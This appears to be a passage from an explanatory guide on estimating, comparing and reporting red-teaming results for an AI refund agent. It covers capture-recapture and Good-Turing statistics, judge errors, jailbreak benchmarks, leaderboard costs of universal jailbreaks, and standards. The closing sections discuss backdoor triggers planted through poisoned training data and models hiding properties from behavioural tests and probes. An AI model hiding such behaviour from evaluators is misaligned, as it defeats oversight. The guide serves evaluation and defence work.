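The estimate also depends on a few judgements about which classes match. If staff decide that two of the 12 shared classes are different, the simple estimate rises from 100 to 120. If they match three more pairs, it falls to 80. A new grouping rule could change it completely. If findings were grouped by component, people might have found faults in six parts of the agent and programs in the same six plus one more. The estimate would then be seven, which would imply that nothing was missed. If findings were grouped by exact wording, the methods might have no classes in common, and the simple formula would divide by zero.

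### Which way the estimate errs

The calculation assumes that the methods work independently, that each method is equally likely to find any of the classes, and that the agent doesn't change between the two searches.

The discovery track deliberately breaks the independence assumption, because its programs start from the testers' findings. They will rediscover many of the same classes, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimate. The 12 shared classes therefore have to come from a period when the methods worked separately, as in the randomised trial.

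The estimate is also too low when some weaknesses are harder to find than others, even if nobody shares anything. Suppose the agent has 300 weaknesses, 75 easy to find and 225 hard.

| | Easy (75) | Hard (225) | Total (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Programs find | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Expected overlap | 11.7 | 0.1 | about 12 |

The shop would see the same 30, 40 and 12 and conclude that there were about 100 weaknesses, when there were three times as many. The overlap comes almost entirely from the easy ones.

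If the methods tend to find different weaknesses, the estimate is too high. For example, 18 weaknesses might be exploitable only through human persuasion, 28 only with machine-made strings, and 12 with either. Once the two methods have found all 58, the formula would still give an estimate of about 40 more. If the methods found 30 and 40 weaknesses with no overlap, Chapman's version of the formula would give a total of 1,270.

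Both versions of the formula miss weaknesses that neither method could have found. For example, if all the testers and programs sent their attacks by email, every total would leave out a flaw that only a poisoned product page could trigger.

Software engineers began using capture-recapture in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after several people had inspected the same software, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* explains that software development does not fully meet the method's assumptions, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial.

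The shop's example has only two "inspectors", people and programs, but the shop can get more by counting each tester and each program run separately. If the testers overlap heavily with one another but hardly at all with the programs, the two methods probably cover different places, and the estimate of 97 is too high. Geer likewise suggests at least three independent penetration tests of the same target. The column also repeats advice from a 1993 study of design reviews to sort faults by how hard they are to find and estimate each group separately. Each group has to be large enough for more than one reviewer to find some of the same faults.

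Another method uses the decline in finds from round to round. If the organization repairs everything it finds in one round and then repeats the search with equal effort, the estimated original total is *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found in the first and second rounds. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, by Aggarwal and Singh, gives a hypothetical example in which a first team finds 80 vulnerabilities and a second finds 60, for an estimated total of 320. This estimate, too, is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the second team had found 65, the estimate would have been 427, and with 55 it would have been 256. Repairs that introduce new weaknesses would also make the estimate unreliable.

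### Classes seen only once

The number of classes that turned up only once is another clue. If most classes have appeared many times, the search has probably found the common ones. If many have appeared only once, there are probably others that it has missed. The *Good-Turing estimate* turns this into a number:

chance that the next draw belongs to a new class ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once and *n* is the number of draws. If the shop samples 500 successful emails from one generator and 20 classes appear once, there is about a 4% chance that the next success will reveal a new class.

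The 4% could come from one class that makes up 4% of successes, or from 400 classes that each make up 0.01%, so it is not an estimate of how many classes remain. A related method, Chao1, also uses the number of classes seen exactly twice, *f*₂, and estimates the number of unseen classes as *f*₁² / (2*f*₂). With 20 classes seen once and ten seen twice, the estimate is 20 unseen classes. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to music, explains that this estimate is a minimum, so any coverage calculated from it is a maximum.

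*STADS* (2018) brought these estimates to fuzzing and credits the idea to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes. In fuzzing, the estimate is the chance that the next input will reveal something new, which helps a tester decide whether to continue. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if a campaign has found no errors, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one.

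The draws have to be independent and come from an unchanging source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate from such draws is within about 23 percentage points of the truth for 500 draws and within five for 10,000. The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller.

Search programs don't draw independently. A program that keeps returning to a trick that works produces few classes seen once, so its search looks nearly complete. Zymet and colleagues' system has the opposite effect, because it never reuses a combination of request and tactics that has succeeded. If each combination counted as a class, every success would be a class seen once, and the estimated probability that the next success would be new would be 100%.

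Fine grouping also inflates the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping by wording counts paraphrases as separate classes, which adds classes seen only once. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured a related effect in data from wearable motion sensors. As they split 14 activities into 44 and then 78 finer states, a growing share of the data fell into states with too few examples, and that share reached about 95% with a still finer division.

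### Few uses on language models

Few studies of language models use these estimates, and hardly any of those studies concern attacks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses Good-Turing estimation to study invented facts, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses similar methods to estimate how many different answers a model might give to one question.

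Li and colleagues come closest to what the shop needs. To help a developer decide when to stop testing, they bound the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen. If a developer checks an ordinary Good-Turing bound after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough, its stated confidence no longer applies, because each check is another chance to be wrong. Li and colleagues' bound holds for all the checks at once with its stated confidence.

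Testing whether new kinds of failure are rarer than some threshold can be described as a betting game. A gambler bets that they are, gains a little money after each session without a new kind of failure, and loses money when one appears. If the gambler becomes rich, new kinds of failure are probably rarer than the threshold.

In a test that sampled from real sessions with coding agents, the true chance that the next session would reveal a new class of failure began at about 15% and fell slowly. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10%. Even then, nearly one session in ten could still reveal a new class, partly because the failures were divided very finely, into 538 classes.

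The result applies to ordinary use, not to attacks. Li and colleagues can correct for testers who try some tasks more often than users do, but only if the difference in frequency is known. Nobody knows how often future fraudsters will try each trick. Their bound also isn't weighted by severity, so a rare disaster counts the same as a rare nuisance. The shop could use the bound for a generator that draws its emails at random, but not for testers or search programs that learn as they go.

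### What finding nothing shows

The retest of the repaired agent needed about 300 attempts with no successes to rule out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3/*n*.

The true success rate may be well above zero even when every test attempt fails. At a rate of 0.5%, 300 attempts would all fail 22% of the time, but 1,000 fraudsters making one attempt each would succeed about five times in total.

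The bound also covers only attempts drawn in the same way. If a generator never writes forged approvals, testing 300 of its emails doesn't show how the system would handle one written by a tester. Kaur makes the general point that the harm could be concentrated in a region that the test almost never samples but that real use enters nearly every time. Attackers look for such regions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists missed vulnerabilities among the known problems of red teaming.

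Kaur's rule that an adaptive campaign counts as one trial makes the bound much weaker. In the shop's trial, six testers and six program runs all failed on 12 of the goals, each making ten attempts per goal in the main comparison. If the 120 attempts on one of those goals were independent, the shop could rule out a success rate above 2.5% per attempt. But they amount to only 12 campaigns, so the shop can rule out only a success rate above 22% per campaign, assuming all 12 were equally strong.

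Failed attempts can still help forecast successful ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each prompt produces the harmful response, even when that probability is tiny. The largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so testers can use a small test to forecast how likely the worst prompts in a much larger set are to produce the response. Such a forecast could warn the shop even after a test produces no harmful responses, though it too applies only to more prompts of the same kind.

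### Can a clean result outweigh a failure?

Kaur defends safety tests against the charge that they are close to worthless. The analysis compares two possible failure rates, one unacceptable and one acceptable, and considers how far a test result should shift the odds between them. Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the largest shift a test can produce within its budget.

How much the test has to reduce the odds that the system is unsafe depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, and the odds start out even, the test has to reduce them by a factor of 100. When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, that takes 915 clean attempts for an unacceptable rate of 1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%. For unacceptable rates below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean attempts would not halve the odds.

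This part of the argument is sound, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The limit of 100,000 attempts is an assumption about budgets, and cheap automated attacks may raise it. But ten times as many attempts would only let a team certify rates one-tenth as high.

Kaur also notes that comparing two systems' failure rates is much harder than bounding one system's rate. A team needs about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur calculated that eight published test suites would have chances ranging from 15% to 59% of detecting that drop.

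Kaur also argues, less convincingly, that above a certain failure rate, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. For 520 prompts, that rate is 0.13%. But when the unacceptable rate is above about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate, as in the earlier comparison of 1% with 0.5%, so it is unsurprising that zero failures favour it more strongly.

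A clean run outweighs an opposing failure only between 0.13% and 0.27%. At 0.2%, for example, the clean run shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 1.7, while a single failure shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.2. Kaur mentions the change of direction, but the headline comparison makes it easy to miss.

The claim also depends on setting the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. If the acceptable rate is 0.001% and the unacceptable one is 1%, a single failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate over the lower one by about five.

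Kaur treats whether a system can produce a harm at all as a separate question. One reproduced failure can settle it, but a clean run provides almost no evidence. If the shop's policy forbids the agent from ever revealing a customer's address, one confirmed disclosure proves that the agent can reveal one, however many clean attempts came before.

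## Reporting results so that others can compare them

An insurer might want to know how risky the refund agent is before covering the shop against fraud. It had no part in choosing the goals, checking the judge or merging the findings, so it relies on the shop's report. It can compare that report with the ones it has from other shops only if they all contain the same information.

Published reports rarely present red-teaming results in a way that lets others compare them. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Developers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what experts or language models cost, and none gave the full monetary cost.

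### What a report needs, and why

Feffer and colleagues suggest that every report cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, the repairs that followed, and any other evaluations of the same system. For exercises that produce attack success rates, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose estimands worth comparing, check that complying with each prompt would count as a successful attack, and report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method where it differs.

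These lists barely overlap. A team could follow Feffer and colleagues' list without publishing a success rate, or follow Chouldechova and colleagues' recommendations without disclosing that nothing was repaired. The insurer needs the items on both lists and a few that neither includes, because each prevents a particular mistake.

| The report should give | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| The target system's version, settings, filters and tools | The insurer credits the model with refusals that came from a filter |
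| The threat model, and the date the shop fixed it | The shop can redefine success after seeing the results |
| The goals, and how the shop chose them | Harmless requests or hand-picked weak spots inflate the rate |
| Attempts per goal, and how they combine into a rate | The best of 392 tries looks like a better attack than a single try |
| Money, hours and computing, including preparation | An attacker that trained for weeks looks as cheap as one that didn't |
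| The judge's error rates for each method | A method that confuses the judge looks stronger than it is |
| Failure classes, and the rule for grouping them | 700 versions of one trick look like 700 weaknesses |
| Repairs, and which attacks the engineers saw | A filter for the stored emails looks like a real fix |
| Other tests of the same system | The insurer can't tell whether anyone covered what this exercise left out |
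| Harms and components that nobody tested | The insurer assumes they passed |
| A log of every attempt | Nobody can check or recalculate the rates |

The log matters most because it can make up for gaps elsewhere. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They add that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed records. If the shop reports only that testers reached 24% of the goals in ten attempts, the insurer will have trouble comparing that figure with other results. With the log, it could calculate the rate for three attempts, leave out the privacy goals, or have another judge score the stored replies.

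Each line of the log should include the goal, method, attacker, attempt number and agent version. It should also include the full exchange, any change to the shop's records, the time and cost, and the verdicts of the judge and of anyone who checked it. The log should also have a line for each refusal by an attack model.

Reports can be comparable even if the attacks differ. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The guidance does not cover red teaming, but it advises evaluators to always score outputs in the same way, while recognizing that they may need different prompts for different models to learn the most each model can do. A red team could likewise keep one judge and one success criterion while each method uses its own attacks.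 The network also asks evaluators who adjust a test partway through to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

### A completed report for the refund agent

All the numbers in this example are invented. "Missed" is the share of real successes that the judge overlooked, and "false" is the share of failed attempts that it counted as successes. Staff confirmed every recorded success, so the rates exclude false ones. If a program's success turned out to be false, its search continued.

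| Method | Access level | Goals | Attempts per goal | Cost | ASR@1 | ASR@K | Judge error (missed / false) | Failure classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Email only | 100 | 10 | $20,000 | 11% | 24% (K = 10) | 4% / 0.1% | 14 |
| AI-assisted | Email only | The same 100 | 50 | $1,500 | 2% | 9% (K = 10), 21% (K = 50) | 10% / 0.5% | 8 |
| Algorithmic | Email only | The same 100 | Up to 200 | $20,000, including $4,000 for set-up | 1% | 12% (K = 10), 45% (K = 200) | 23% / 0.8% | 11 |
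| Targeted (planted document) | Can change a document that a customer forwards | 30 others | 10 | $9,000 | 40% | 70% (K = 10) | 8% / 0.3% | 5 |

The insurer can compare the three ASR@10 rates for attacks by email because the goals, the access and the number of attempts are the same. The testers had the highest rate, 24%. The judge missed more of the program's successes, but correcting for that would raise the program's rate from 12% to only about 16%.

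Readers can use the log to check whether chance could explain the rest of the gap. Suppose that, within ten attempts, the testers reached 18 goals that the program missed, and the program reached six that the testers missed. Flipping a fair coin 24 times would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. However, the program's 12% and the AI-assisted method's 9% are too close to rank those two methods.

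The insurer shouldn't rank the methods by ASR@K, because the rates of 24%, 21% and 45% come from 10, 50 and 200 attempts respectively. It can still compare the testers' 24% with the program's 45% to see what $20,000 achieved with each method.

The 70% for planted documents isn't comparable with any other row, because the attacker's access and the goals both differ. It could serve as a baseline if the shop repeats the same attack on the same 30 goals after a repair.

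Costs can be added across the four tests, which gives a total of $50,500. Adding the failure classes would give 38, but there are only 27 distinct classes because some methods found the same ones. The testers found 14 classes and another method found 11, but this doesn't show that the testers' finds were more varied, because the two methods had different numbers of successes. The written findings should accompany the table, because a trivial refund and a very expensive one each count as one goal.

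### HarmBench, JailbreakBench and later benchmarks

In 2024, researchers tried to make results comparable by standardizing the test. The benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench each specify a list of harmful requests, a judge and the settings of the target system. JailbreakBench also collects the attack prompts so that others can rerun them.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a HarmBench finding that measured success rates fall as the target system's responses get longer, perhaps because the judge's errors change with length. Two teams that cut off responses at different points could therefore report different rates for the same attack, a problem they can avoid by using the same fixed length.

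A standard test also has to be widely used. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on the leading models by March 2024. Developers tended to report results from a few benchmarks they had chosen. Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford therefore ran five benchmarks, including HarmBench, on 24 models themselves.

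A fixed test still has judging errors. JailbreakBench gives everyone the same judge, but that judge recorded many false successes in Mu's test, and the share of false successes may differ between attacks. A fixed test also doesn't represent adaptive attackers well, because a defence can learn to stop the stored prompts, while a real attacker would change them.

Conley and Chang object that HarmBench and MLCommons' AILuminate use single prompts by design and so understate the risk from repeated attempts. The general objection is sound, because an attacker who can continue after a refusal has more options. However, Conley and Chang's own results are mixed, since attacks on all three Amazon models succeeded less often in the multi-turn tests, and their company, Cisco, sells AI security products.

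They suggest that developers publish success rates for each family of attack strategies with every release, and flag a model for manual review if its results under two kinds of test differ by more than 15 percentage points. If the two kinds are single-turn and multi-turn tests, six of the seven models in the earlier table would need a review, so the rule would be of little help in setting priorities.

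Reporting by attack family also requires everyone to use the same families. In February, the industry consortium MLCommons (2026) released a taxonomy that puts each single-prompt attack in exactly one category, according to how it manipulates the model. MLCommons also recommends checking the judge separately for each family, because a judge that does well on average can still do badly on one family.

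To measure the effect of an attack, version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark defined a "Resilience Gap", which is the share of acceptable responses to plain requests minus the share under attack, with the same judges for both. A report should give both rates, because the gap can mislead on its own. If one system falls from 95% to 85% and another from 70% to 65%, the second has the smaller gap but is worse in both tests. A negative gap, which some models had in version 1.0, is a reason to check the judges.

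#### A fixed attacker and a price

FAR.AI's leaderboard holds the attacker's toolkit constant and reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which must work on most requests in a domain. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the toolkit combines more than 60 publicly documented techniques. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two models above $14,200.

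These prices are easy to compare, but they depend on the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that they apply to a low-effort attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools. FAR.AI also tried attacks that experts helped design and judged them by the same definition of success.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks |
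|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |

If each attack counts at most once, experts succeeded with 77% of their attacks on Grok and random search with 6.3%. For Gemini the rates were 46% and 1.8%. The same measure can therefore be used for people and programs, but the published price is only for random search, the weaker attacker. The announcement could also confuse readers, because it describes the expert attacks as having "raised those counts" to 385 and 231. Its stated totals, 448 and 249, show that these figures exclude the random search successes and need to be added to them.

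### Official standards in December 2026

The international standard that would most directly cover the shop's report, ISO/IEC 42119-7 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*), is unfinished. The standards bodies registered this red teaming specification in April 2025, and *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, still lists it as planned. The standard's scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings but mentions no metric.

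ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is a published standard on the general use of software-testing methods on AI. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which a working group has drafted, will cover the assessment of systems that generate text, with methods that include red teaming. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore proposed the standard in April and that one aim is to make results more comparable.

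In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and making only claims that the test supports. The draft applies to automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

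A second draft, described in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps each organisation design an assessment around its own goals. That flexibility would suit the shop, but two organisations that designed their own tests would still need some shared goals, attempt counts and scoring rules to compare results.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has firmer requirements. According to the International Network, its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that the test measures what it should, that its results carry over to real use, and that someone else can repeat it. These requirements would rule out many bad tests, but a developer could meet them with either ASR@1 or ASR@200, so two compliant reports might not be comparable.

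In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, proposed a way to rate individual jailbreaks. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the proposal covers safeguards against cyber misuse. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that it scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria: how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

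The capability score compares the jailbreak with tools that attackers already have, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than it does today. Every rating therefore needs a date. The framework also adds its scores together, although each is only a rank. The forum reduces this problem by letting the capability score constrain the others. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

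Formal requirements may also change what red teams are willing to report. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses.

### Reasons to publish less

#### Working attacks

A complete log also contains working attacks, so publishing it carries risk. Feffer and colleagues found that some developers withheld details they considered too sensitive, and suggest that a team justify whatever it withholds or delays. A team can report its costs and list the areas nobody tested with little risk.

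Organisations differ in what they withhold. MLCommons published results for 39 systems in version 0.5 of its benchmark, but didn't name the systems. All but four got a lower grade under attack, which shows buyers that attacks usually make systems less safe but doesn't help them choose one. FAR.AI named the models and withheld some of the attacks. This is more useful to buyers and probably doesn't help attackers any more than MLCommons's approach does.

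The shop could publish the rates, costs, judging errors and a general description of the goals, and give the full log only to auditors under a confidentiality agreement. If an attack also works on the underlying model, the shop should send it to the model's developer at once and set a date for publishing a description. A deadline may help get the flaw fixed. Researchers who found that they could make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI 90 days before publishing, but according to Feffer and colleagues, OpenAI made its changes only after the paper came out.

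#### Cost

A program can keep the log, so most of the extra cost of a comparable report comes from checking the judge. If the shop has two people each label 200 responses per method, at two minutes a response, the labeling takes about 53 hours. At the testers' rate that costs $10,700, roughly a fifth of the cost of the tests. A smaller shop might check the judge only for the methods it intends to compare, and present its other results as written findings. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

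#### Defences tuned to the score

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that any test people must pass creates pressure to train for it. If every shop had to publish its result on the same 100 goals, engineers would soon defend against those 100. The scores would improve even if fraudsters with other goals succeeded as often as before.

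Keeping the goals secret reduces this problem, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the goals break any rule. Such a check exposed the harmless "political activities" prompts. An outside organisation could hold a large pool of goals, draw a new sample for each round and publish each sample once it is no longer in use. The scoring rules and attempt counts would stay the same from year to year.

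A fixed public list of attacks can still set a minimum. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards consists of attacks that other developers already defend against, so failing it is much more informative than passing it.

### The audit gap

Even a complete red-teaming report doesn't contain enough information to answer some of the questions governments now ask about AI. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and compared the access needed to produce the evidence each one accepts with the access independent evaluators can usually get. They call the difference the *audit gap*. By their ratings, special access agreements could narrow the gap for the EU AI Act's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models. The evidence for California's SB-53 requires access that independent evaluators don't have at scale. The gap is smallest for Singapore's AI Verify, because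 testers can check many of its claims from a system's outputs.

The size of the problem depends on the claim. The refund agent's report could support some claims but not others.

| Claim | Can red teaming support it? |
|---|---|
| Someone can make the agent reveal a customer's address | Yes, with one confirmed case |
| Testers like these reach about 24% of such goals in ten attempts | Yes, for this agent, these goals and this access |
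| The agent has no hidden trigger that makes it leak data | No |

Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. In Kaur's terms, a result that is equally likely either way doesn't change the odds that the model has the property, no matter how many attempts the team makes. If a poisoned training example taught the agent to leak data when it sees a particular phrase, testing it on 10,000 emails without that phrase would not reveal the behavior.

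That argument is conclusive only if the model hides the property perfectly. Suppose the shop's tests would expose 30% of agents with a hidden trigger and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then lower the probability of a trigger from, say, 50% to about 41%, which is weak evidence against a trigger. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge they would reconsider if evaluators regularly caught hidden objectives before release by studying behaviour alone.

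They propose adding evidence from inside the model. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and *activation patching* changes that activity to find which parts cause a behaviour. They would also compare the model before and after safety training. In one study they cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But that study's researchers had access to the model's internals and to labelled examples, which independent evaluators normally lack.

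Under the proposal, an independent evaluator would repeat the developer's analysis on secure hardware and publish the outcome even if the analysis failed. Seth and Sankarapu want this to start as a voluntary pilot because they don't think the methods are mature enough to close the gap. A probe may give the same result every time without detecting the property that matters, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe.

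Their count of mismatches is tentative because they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, and because deciding what access an evaluator can normally get takes judgement. The argument about hidden properties doesn't depend on that count, so the shop's report should list hidden triggers as untested, even if every email in the log failed.
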